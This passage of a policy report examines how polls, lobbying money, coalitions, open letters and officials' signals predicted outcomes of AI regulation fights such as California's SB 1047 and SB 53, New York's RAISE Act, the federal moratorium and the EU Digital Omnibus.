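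If a super PAC network won't randomise its ads, researchers can compare neighbouring counties in the same congressional district that belong to different television markets. Because their local channels come from different cities, voters in one county may see the ads many times and voters in the other hardly at all. This works best in large rural districts and would be useless in Bores's Manhattan district, which lies within a single market.

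None of these designs would show whether AI policy moved voters if the ads didn't mention it, and most of the networks' ads didn't. Testing that would require showing an ad about a candidate's position on AI in randomly chosen areas and the usual ad about drug prices or Trump in the rest, with the same candidate and the same spending. The difference between the two groups' votes would measure the effect of the AI message compared with the usual one.

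## Coalitions: who endorses, who opposes and who was paid to appear

Few voters weigh in on a particular bill between elections, but organisations do. Campaigners on both sides of AI policy publish lists of groups and people who agree with them, and cite the length of these lists as evidence of support. In 2026 one list had 1,324 employees of AI companies, and another had more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates" recruited by an industry group. The shorter list is better evidence, because some of the employees had something to lose by signing, while the advocates only had to fill in a web form.

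### How to record a coalition

A coalition here means everyone who takes the same side on a proposal, whether or not they work together. Committee analyses are the best record of who is in one. In California, committee staff analyse each bill and list the organisations that sent letters for or against it. Congress has no equivalent, so researchers have to collect positions from public statements. The nonprofit MapLight collected about 130,000 positions this way on bills from 2005 to 2018. Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020) warn in *Large-N bill positions data from MapLight.org* that MapLight's research process affected which bills and groups it covered.

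Other records need more careful interpretation. A committee's chair usually has the most say over who testifies, so a panel of witnesses who favor a policy may only show that the chair favors it. Anyone can answer a public consultation, including hundreds of people who paste in the same text. An open letter shows what its signatories could agree on, which may be much less than each of them wants. When a group publishes a scorecard grading politicians on an issue, the grades depend on which votes and statements the group chose to count.

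Each entry in the record should have six fields:

- the organisation's name
- its type, such as company, trade association, union, church or advocacy group
- its main funder, so that five groups with one donor don't look like five independent voices
- its position on this proposal, as opposed to "AI regulation" in general
- the date, since groups change sides after amendments, and joining early is riskier than joining a bill that is about to pass
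- any condition, such as "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended".

Trackers can easily leave out the condition attached to a company's position. If a company opposes a bill only because of one clause, a tracker who records plain opposition will overestimate how hard the company will fight once the sponsor removes the clause.

Good records can also reveal unannounced alliances. Researchers applied an algorithm to *CHORUS*, a dataset of interest groups' positions on state bills, to find organisations that tend to take the same side. The resulting coalitions often matched industries, with important exceptions.

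### Why ten more names may add nothing

Geoffrey Lorenz's finding that committees favour bills with varied supporters grew out of a dissertation, *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2017), which sets out the method in full. Lorenz analysed 4,757 congressional bills from 2005 to 2014, using MapLight's records of which organisations supported or opposed each one. Each organisation had one of 430 codes for its industry or cause. Three drug companies share a code and count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. Lorenz subtracted the number of interests opposing each bill from the number supporting it, and called the result net interest diversity.

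The study then estimated how diversity, the number of organisations and campaign contributions each related to a committee's chance of taking up the bill, controlling for the sponsor's party, committee seat and other factors. A rise of about 18 interests, from one standard deviation below average diversity to one above, went with a 9.3% increase in that probability. The equivalent rise in the number of organisations went with a 10.8% decrease. Contributions had no clear effect.

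Suppose a bill has more supporters than opponents and a 30% chance of committee action. Based on the model's coefficients, ten more supporters, each from an industry or cause not yet on the list, would raise that chance to about 34%. Ten more from an industry already on the list would lower it to about 27%. But in the article published in 2020, Lorenz found little association between coalition size and committee action, so these extra names probably have no effect. They could help a side that is badly outnumbered, because committees were more likely to act on bills where the two sides were closely matched.

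These effects are small compared with that of the sponsor's position. The odds of committee action were about 12 times as high for a bill from a majority-party committee member as for one from a minority-party legislator who wasn't on the committee. Organisations may also prefer to back bills with good prospects, so the association doesn't prove that diversity caused committees to act.

Lorenz found the link under divided government, when no single party controls the House, the Senate and the White House, but no clear link under unified government. The proposed explanation is that committee chairs don't want to waste time on bills that will die later, and a varied coalition is a sign that a bill can attract votes from both parties. Government will be divided from January 2027, so the finding is relevant to the next Congress.

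In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz gives two examples from 2017. The Republican bill to replace the Affordable Care Act failed, and its opponents represented a much wider range of interests than its supporters. The Republican tax bill passed even though more organisations opposed it than supported it, and its supporters were the more diverse group. Republicans controlled the whole government that year, so the examples illustrate a link between diverse support and success but are a weak test of it.

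Two other studies partly support this. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation had significantly more influence on federal agencies' rules, but that bipartisan or richer coalitions did not. According to PoliSciData, Wiebke Marie Junk studied lobbying on 50 issues in five European countries and found that diverse coalitions did better on prominent issues, while uniform coalitions did better on obscure ones. A diverse coalition may therefore help a prominent AI safety bill more than it helps a technical rule about the format of incident reports.

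Campaigners can also make a coalition look more diverse than it is. Jesse Crosson, a co-author of Lorenz's, explains in the Niskanen Center's *Counterproductive interest group polarization* that groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to unite their party's coalition. If a teachers' union endorses an AI testing bill mainly because allied Democratic groups asked it to, the bill's support looks broader, but legislators learn little about what teachers want. An endorsement is more informative if the endorser gives something up to make it, was expected to take the other side, or follows it with money and staff.

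### What it cost to sign

Most signatories of the largest public statement on AI safety so far gave up very little by signing it. In that statement, from October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for building it.

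In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) lists the best-known names for the institute. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the evangelical leader Walter Kim and Prince Harry.

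The statement's signatories are unusually varied, which is its main strength by Lorenz's measure. But an actor or a retired admiral risks little by signing. Bannon, a former aide to President Trump, took some risk by publicly disagreeing with a president who had embraced AI. Hinton and Bengio had warned about AI for years, so their signatures added little information.

The number of signatures is even less informative. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. An undated copy of the statement shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Another of the institute's pages shows 134,015 beside the statement, probably a later count. Silicon Valley didn't heed the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training, according to Semafor's *New petition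 calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

Employees who disagree with their own company risk more. In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept military terms that Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that more than 200 employees of the two companies publicly backed Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported a total of nearly a thousand. The employees were asking their companies to turn down business that a rival had already lost, so this is strong evidence of conviction, though only about military uses.

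"Pacing the Frontier", which employees of several AI companies published on 28 July 2026, had more signatures but was less risky to sign at some companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that it asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. It didn't ask any company to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

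A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day had 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss, so the signatures from Google and Meta are probably more informative. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) withheld their names, which suggests that some thought signing was risky.

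Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports a tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The tally dates from the day the letter came out, so those who hadn't signed weren't necessarily opposed.

The letter attracted so many names partly because its request was mild. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks it asked for about as much as such a group would agree to. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, objected that the letter understated the risk and that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean anything from hacking to human extinction. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but it doesn't show how many would use that option.

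The "Pacing the Frontier" petition led some officials to take a public position. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed it a week later in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws went further in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, urging the AI companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

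Companies that are allies on one AI rule can be opponents on another, and a company's absence from a joint letter can be as informative as its signature. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Nvidia and other large technology firms wrote to policymakers days before "Pacing the Frontier", urging them not to ban open-source AI models. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic was missing from that letter. In June, however, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had jointly asked Congress for safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

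### What AI researchers say in surveys

A letter shows only the views of people who chose to sign it, but a survey can also reach people who disagree. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey emailed in mid-2024 to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

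Opponents of safety rules could quote the 3%, but the question records only each researcher's top concern, as when voters are asked for their single most important issue. A researcher who worries most about criminals using AI might also want companies to test their models for that danger. Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want, which was a separate category in the survey. The response rate was also low: about 7.6% of those invited started the survey, and 4.3% were in the final sample. The survey also took place two years before OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

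O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise two surveys from 2025. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic about AI than the public but also wanted more regulation. Among 475 members of a leading AI research association, 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing human-level AI. Researchers therefore seem to favour more rules, but most wouldn't give extinction as their main reason.

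### Six factions, two labels

News reports and spending trackers often sort AI groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Gage argues that these labels hide six factions:

- The Tech Right, which funds Leading the Future, thinks regulation protects established companies and helps China.
- AI Safety, which includes Public First, fears catastrophe and wants binding rules for the most advanced developers, with both parties behind them.
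- AI Populists, including Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, think the main problem is who controls AI.
- MAGA Populists are Trump supporters who distrust the technology industry, and many of them turned against data centers.
- AI Ethics groups, which generally focus on present harms such as bias, have influence but didn't spend on the elections.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills.

Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, an affiliate of Higher Ground Labs, which backs technology for progressive campaigns. This Democratic alignment may explain the name "Tech Right" for Leading the Future, which also backed Democrats.

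The alliance looks strongest on data centers, where left-wing and right-wing populists opposed the Tech Right and won 40 of 41 local votes. But Anthropic, the AI Safety faction's largest known funder, belongs to the Data Center Coalition, a trade association that has set up local-sounding groups in eight states, such as Virginia Connects, to run ads for data centers (Moore, 2026, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*). So the alliance that won those votes doesn't include everyone that trackers call pro-safety.

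Opposition to preemption is probably the better example of unity. In November 2025, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the progressive Demand Progress and the children's group Common Sense Media all campaigned against blocking state AI laws. They could do this without agreeing on what the states should do next.

The groups find it harder to agree when they have to write a rule. Mandatory testing is a central aim for AI Safety groups, but it wouldn't address the AI Populists' main complaint, which is about who owns the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues make a version of the AI Ethics objection, that the AI safety field has put speculative dangers ahead of immediate ones that affect people unequally. Bannon and Hinton both supported a prohibition on superintelligence, but Anthropic is unlikely to pay for a campaign to ban the kind of systems AI companies are trying to build.

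The factions' election strategies also conflict. Public First backed candidates of both parties, while the AI Populists mostly attacked Republicans. Public First's money comes largely from an AI company, so the AI Populists' campaign to make AI company money a political liability could also hurt Public First's candidates. A tracker should therefore record each faction's position separately, and count a "pro-safety" coalition only when several factions have endorsed the same text.

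### Half a million names at about a dollar each

In February 2026, Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, announced it had signed up more than 500,000 supporters. By early March it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads that asked people for their contact details, according to Google and Meta data in Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. People had seen the ads between 10 and 12 million times. If the ads produced the whole list, each name cost about a dollar.

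The names seem to belong to real people, but it isn't clear what those people support. Some ads asked them to help the American AI industry "beat China". Another said that "Congress must act now", which someone who wanted strict rules might gladly have signed. The group's template letter asks legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Spread evenly across the 435 House districts, 500,000 supporters would be about 1,150 per district of roughly 760,000 residents.

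Build American AI didn't address Transformer's questions. It had already told Axios (*AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*, 2026) that it built its list of supporters through online petitions and digital outreach, and that they were calling and writing to Congress but not donating. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, said leading the world in AI was "deeply appealing" to Americans. The group could fairly add that campaigns of all kinds recruit through ads, and that ads can reach people who already agree. Brad Carson of the rival group Public First called the list "vaporware".

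A bought list can still be useful to its owner. Transformer compares it to Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the crypto exchange Coinbase, which gave candidates letter grades and organised supporters to contact Congress. Few of those supporters became effective organisers, but the group could present a handful of companies' demands as the wishes of "crypto voters", which politicians found harder to dismiss.

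The industry has also paid people to promote its views. WIRED reported that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video promoting Build American AI's messages. In August, Build American AI said it had $50 million and would defend data centers with ads and "grassroots engagement", starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

Transformer points out that Public First Action, which opposes Leading the Future, presents itself as fighting "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was then worth $380 billion. Public First's budget shows that Anthropic cares about AI rules, but it is no better evidence of public support than Leading the Future's budget.

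The Future of Life Institute checks signatures on its open letters, using email verification, spam filters and a staff review. But it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, so advertising may have prompted some signatures since then. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's poll had found that 5% supported the current unregulated development of AI, and Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as opposed to a race, including people who may have been undecided.

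### Telling bought support from existing support

Google and Meta publish data on political ads, so anyone can compare a group's ad spending with the growth of its list of supporters. A list that grows only while the ads run probably depends on them. The ads should also match what the group asks legislators to do, and Build American AI's ads did so only some of the time.

What supporters do after joining is more informative than how they joined. Writing a letter in one's own words, giving $20 or spending an evening at a hearing takes more effort than filling in a web form. If 1% of Build American AI's 500,000 supporters called Congress without being prompted, legislators would learn more from those 5,000 calls than from the other 495,000 names.

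It also helps to ask whether the supporters were active before the funder arrived, and whether the group has ever taken a position its funder dislikes. The Ohio residents who collected signatures against data centers easily pass the first test, since many organised because of a project near their homes. The Google and OpenAI employees who opposed their companies' military negotiations pass the second test.

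The most direct check is to survey a random sample of people on the list, describe a real bill with arguments for and against it, and ask whether they support it and remember signing up. Only the group can do this, because nobody else has the names, but a few hundred interviews would cost much less than the ads did.

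## How the indicators did on laws already decided

American and European governments settled five prominent disputes over AI rules between September 2024 and July 2026, so forecasters can check which indicators predicted the outcomes. Public opinion leaned towards the stricter side in all five. That side won two, got a much weaker law than it wanted in a third, and lost the other two.

### SB 1047: popular, passed and vetoed

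Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30 to 9, according to the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill (CalChamber, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

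Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28% to 80% across polls, mostly because the questions were worded differently. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found 77% support in May, using a description that left out the opponents' case. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave both sides' arguments in July and found 59% in favour and 20% against. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national survey for one of the bill's co-sponsors, found 80% in favour and 20% against in September. Only Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) found more opposition than support, with 28% in favour and 46% against after respondents read that small start-ups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars.

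The fairest of the five polls was probably AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, because the institute agreed the wording with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was sceptical of the bill. In mid-September, 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. When the pollsters named prominent people on each side, support fell to 48% and opposition rose to 33%. Even that result, two weeks before the governor vetoed the bill, would have suggested that he would sign it.

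The registered positions also looked good for the bill. In June, California Assembly staff listed 39 supporters and 19 opponents, plus four groups whose position depended on amendments. But most of the supporters were AI safety groups, small AI companies and their investors, though a few, such as the Service Employees International Union, were not. The opponents included fuel retailers, manufacturers, advertisers, land title companies and a trade body for suppliers of road barriers. The opposition was probably stronger by Lorenz's measure, which counts different kinds of interest instead of the number of groups.

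The best-known supporters and opponents took sides later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Elon Musk, prominent AI researchers and more than 125 entertainers backed the bill, while Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Pluribus News also lists Google as an opponent, and quotes a letter in which Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic was the only large company in the industry on the bill's side, and it stopped short of a full endorsement.

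Lobbying reports were no help in predicting the veto of SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) found that Google reported $10.7 million of lobbying in California that quarter, the largest quarterly total by any organisation in a decade. Nearly $10 million of it went to two associations that advertised against bills on paying for journalism, leaving about $1 million for everything else Google lobbied on, including SB 1047. California's forms, like the federal ones, don't show spending by bill. The reports also came too late, because the quarter ended the day after the veto.

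Wiener had already given up a lot to get the bill that far. The official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the August version dropped a new regulatory division and the threat of perjury charges. It also replaced a ban on releasing models that "can" cause critical harm with one on models that "will" cause or materially enable it. KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) reports that Wiener also removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. One change made the bill stricter by moving the start of outside audits from 2028 to 2026.

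Newsom's remarks were the best evidence of whether he would veto the bill. He told a technology conference in September that it would "have a chilling effect on the industry", as TheWrap reported, and Wiener said the governor's office hadn't engaged with his office while the bill moved through the legislature. But Newsom also told the Los Angeles Times that with such a bill "it depends on who the last person on the call was", so a careful forecaster might have put the chance of a veto at 70% but not at 95%.

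The veto was final in practice. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. SB 1047 had 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly.

### The moratorium: a close fight that ended 99 to 1

In May 2025, the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, without Democrats being able to filibuster it. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the Senate's version would only have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

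Polls and coalitions both suggested the moratorium would fail. A May survey for Common Sense Media, which was campaigning against the moratorium, found that 59% of voters opposed it, and that Republicans did so by 50% to 31%. A majority of Republican governors wrote to Congress against it, as did more than 260 state lawmakers. Its supporters included the White House, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz, and the industry that supplied most of Washington's AI lobbyists. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

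The moratorium nearly survived anyway. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* follows the last three days:

- On Sunday 29 June, Cruz agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. It would last five years and exempt laws protecting children and performers.
- That night, the legal research group LawAI published an analysis arguing that the exemptions might not work.
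- On Monday, advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, and the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly lobbied Blackburn's office. By late evening she had left the deal.
- Early on Tuesday, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The congressional record, copied in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), confirms the 99–1 count. But Cruz, who wrote the provision, had given up on it by then and voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The 99 also included longtime opponents and senators who would have accepted the compromise a day earlier. Once the deal had collapsed, its supporters had nothing to gain from a recorded vote for an unpopular policy.

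No roll call shows whether the compromise had a majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed it, four Republicans would have had to join them to remove it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Cruz saying that it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. Cruz had an interest in saying so, and Axios (2025) reports that other Republicans objected because they valued their own states' laws or feared losing internet grants. The budget bill as a whole passed the Senate 51 to 50, according to Inside Privacy, so Republican leaders could lose few votes over anything that divided their party.

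The 99 votes weren't votes for AI safety rules either. In a statement to MeriTalk, Blackburn said the compromise could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Transformer credits AI safety groups with much of the campaign, but guesses that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. That fits Blackburn's behavior, since she accepted a deal that would have blocked such laws, then abandoned it over child safety. Despite the 99 to 1 vote, Congress was considering preemption again that November.

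### SB 53: the second attempt in California

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. After the veto, he had set up an expert working group, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, and its final report in June 2025 recommended published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener, who wrote both bills, based SB 53 on those recommendations. It doesn't require audits or a shutdown mechanism or ban the release of dangerous models, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. A California Legislature analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

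The final Senate votes would not have shown which of the two bills would become law. SB 53 passed 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and SB 1047 passed 30 to 9. SB 53 did have a smoother start, with no recorded opposition in three Senate committees or in the first floor vote, which was 37 to 0. General polls would not have helped much either, because Californians had favoured SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

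The list of registered positions had changed much more. The floor analysis from the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) lists 48 supporters and eight opponents. Seven of SB 1047's 19 opponents also opposed this bill, but the fuel retailers, manufacturers and land title companies were no longer listed. The supporters now included the state's labour federation, the California Democratic Party, the University of California and an ironworkers' council. The broader coalition was now the one supporting the bill, whereas for SB 1047 it had been the one opposing it.

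On 8 September, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back the bill, KQED reported. The official list of supporters, which staff dated the next day, omits this endorsement, the most informative one the bill received. The same document also leaves the trade group Chamber of Progress off its list of opponents, although it quotes the group's arguments for two pages.

It's hard to say how much Anthropic's endorsement helped the bill. A company that would have to follow the rules was telling legislators they were workable, which made it harder for trade groups to say otherwise. But Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before the signing, when it was already based on the governor's own report and close to passing. Anthropic's support may have been as much a response to the bill's good prospects as a cause of them. Newsom's position was visible much earlier. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*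 (2024), he objected to rules based only on a model's size, but also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and promised to work on legislation.

### The RAISE Act: what "passed" left out

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Supporters cited a poll in which more than 80% of New Yorkers backed it, while technology investors and trade groups campaigned against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it into law that December.

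New York's final law is quite different from the bill that legislators passed. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, early in the next session. Hochul used that process to replace much of the text with language from SB 53.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed with Hochul in December |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Banned | No ban |
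| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Companies covered | More than $100 million spent on training computation | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State oversight office | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The final law dropped the ban on risky releases, the only provision that could have stopped a company from doing something it wanted to do, and cut the fines by 90%. Its revenue test could also exclude a well-funded company that trains powerful models but sells very little. Supporters kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much stricter than California's 15 days for most incidents, and gained an oversight office that wasn't in the original bill. Someone who cared mainly about transparency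 could fairly call the result a success.

Both June votes were well above the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. But New York's legislature almost never overrides governors, and Hochul could wait until the end of the year to act, long after members had gone home. The sponsors therefore had less bargaining power than one would expect from such large majorities. Hochul's request for a rewrite predicted the final text much better than the votes or the poll did.

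Forecasting each provision of a bill separately is one way to avoid being misled. "New York will require safety plans" and "New York will ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models" had very different chances in June 2025, even though both provisions were in the same bill and had the same votes.

### The Digital Omnibus: a delay after an official denial

The EU's AI Act set later start dates for its duties on high-risk systems: August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The duties would have taken effect by default, so companies that wanted a delay needed a new law. The European Commission has to propose such a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have to agree on it.

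In July 2025, according to Transformer, the heads of large European companies, including ASML and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause, and Denmark's digital minister called for something similar. Denmark had just begun its six-month turn chairing the Council. A Commission spokesperson replied that "there is no grace period. There is no pause." In November, the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws.

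The amendment to the AI Act took effect in late July 2026, days before the first duties for high-risk systems were due. It postponed those duties to December 2027 and the duties for regulated products to August 2028. Companies had asked for a 24-month delay and got 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second.

A forecast based on polls would have been wrong. In a Eurobarometer survey published in early 2025, 84% of Europeans said AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. But the question wasn't about start dates, and someone could want careful management and still accept a delay. Very few Europeans can have had an opinion on when the duties for high-risk systems should begin. More than 100 civil society groups objected to the Omnibus, but no company of ASML's size backed them.

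The spokesperson's denial shows that official statements can't always be taken at face value. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, had already told ministers in June that the EU shouldn't rule out postponing parts of it if the technical standards weren't ready. The spokesperson was describing the current policy, and announcing doubts about a legal deadline would have encouraged companies to stop preparing for it. Newsom, by contrast, had chosen to criticize a popular bill from his own party.

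Lobbying may not have been the only cause of the delay. The standards companies would use to show compliance were badly behind schedule, and even governments that fully supported the Act could have thought it unfair to enforce duties that were not yet fully defined. The companies' campaign and the missing standards both favoured postponement, so it's unclear from this case which mattered more.

### What happens to majorities in general

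Larger studies also find that a majority in the polls often doesn't get the policy it wants. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with law in all 50 states on 39 policies, including ones on abortion, health care and education. Few polls interview enough people in a small state, so Lax and Phillips used national surveys to estimate how different kinds of people answered, then adjusted for the makeup of each state's population. State policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

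Lax and Phillips also found that states with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it. Polls can therefore help predict which states will act first, even though a 60% majority in one state doesn't guarantee a law there. Policy matched opinion more often on prominent issues and in states with more professional legislatures. California has a full-time legislature and SB 1047 was prominent by the standards of AI bills, but it did not become law despite majority support.

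Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the best-known study of national policy. For 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes, they estimated the views of people with middle and high incomes, recorded where major interest groups stood, and checked whether each change happened within four years. Changes that about 80% of the public favoured happened about 43% of the time. After accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups, they found that the average citizen's view had almost no independent effect.

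Critics accept the data but dispute the conclusion. Omar Bashir showed in 2015 that the statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and that its method could understate the influence of average citizens. Peter Enns argued, also in 2015, that when rich and middle-income people want the same thing, middle-income people are represented regardless of whose influence produced the policy. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

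The dispute over rich and middle-income voters may not matter much for AI rules, because Lundgren and Tallberg found that better-off respondents also leaned towards safety, though less strongly. The finding about interest groups is more relevant, and it is a reason to watch for division in the industry. Gilens and Page subtracted the groups against a change from the groups in favour, so a large company that moves from opposing a change to supporting it shifts the balance twice.

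Majorities may also lose because politicians misjudge public opinion. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (David Broockman and Christopher Skovron, 2018) surveyed 3,765 state-level politicians about nine issues. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than those constituents actually were. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) found similar errors in a survey of about 100 senior congressional staff. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had more distorted views of their constituents.

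Experiments that gave politicians good polls to correct their ignorance of public opinion have had mixed results. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled 10,690 New Mexicans on a spending proposal and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote with their constituents. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered 2,346 legislators an online dashboard of local opinion, but only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better at estimating what their constituents thought. The New Mexico study may have worked better because it concerned a single imminent vote.

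Legislators voted with the majority in polls on both SB 1047 and RAISE, and the governors who vetoed the first and weakened the second had seen those polls quoted for months. Misjudged public opinion therefore doesn't explain either outcome. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested to KQED that many people in Sacramento couldn't predict SB 1047's effects and, after hearing so many warnings from industry, may have thought a veto was safer.

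### The five cases side by side

The table shows whether each indicator, read before the decision, pointed towards what happened.

| Case | Polls | Money | Coalitions | Decision-makers' signals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Wrong: four of five polls favoured it | Unclear: no spending by bill | Mixed: more supporters, but more varied opponents | Right: Newsom criticised it in public | Veto |
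| Federal moratorium | Right: 59% opposed | Wrong: most AI lobbyists worked for industry | Right: most Republican governors opposed it | Wrong until the last night: Blackburn had a deal | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| SB 53 | Right, but similar to the polls on SB 1047 | Unclear: no spending by bill | Right: 48 to 8, plus Anthropic | Right: it followed Newsom's working group | Signed |
| RAISE Act | Right on passage, wrong on content | Unclear | Partly right: industry opposed the June text | Right: Hochul asked for a rewrite | Signed, much weaker |
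| Digital Omnibus | Wrong, though no question was about the delay | Right: industry wanted the delay | Right: large companies and the Danish government | Mixed: a denial and an earlier hint | Duties delayed |

These five cases can't give a reliable success rate for any indicator. If an indicator had been right in three of five randomly chosen cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. But these cases weren't chosen at random. They are famous because they reached a dramatic decision, so the table leaves out the many bills that died quietly in committee. The cases also aren't independent, because SB 53 was a response to the veto of SB 1047 and the final RAISE Act borrowed from SB 53. Hindsight also makes the signals look clearer than they were.

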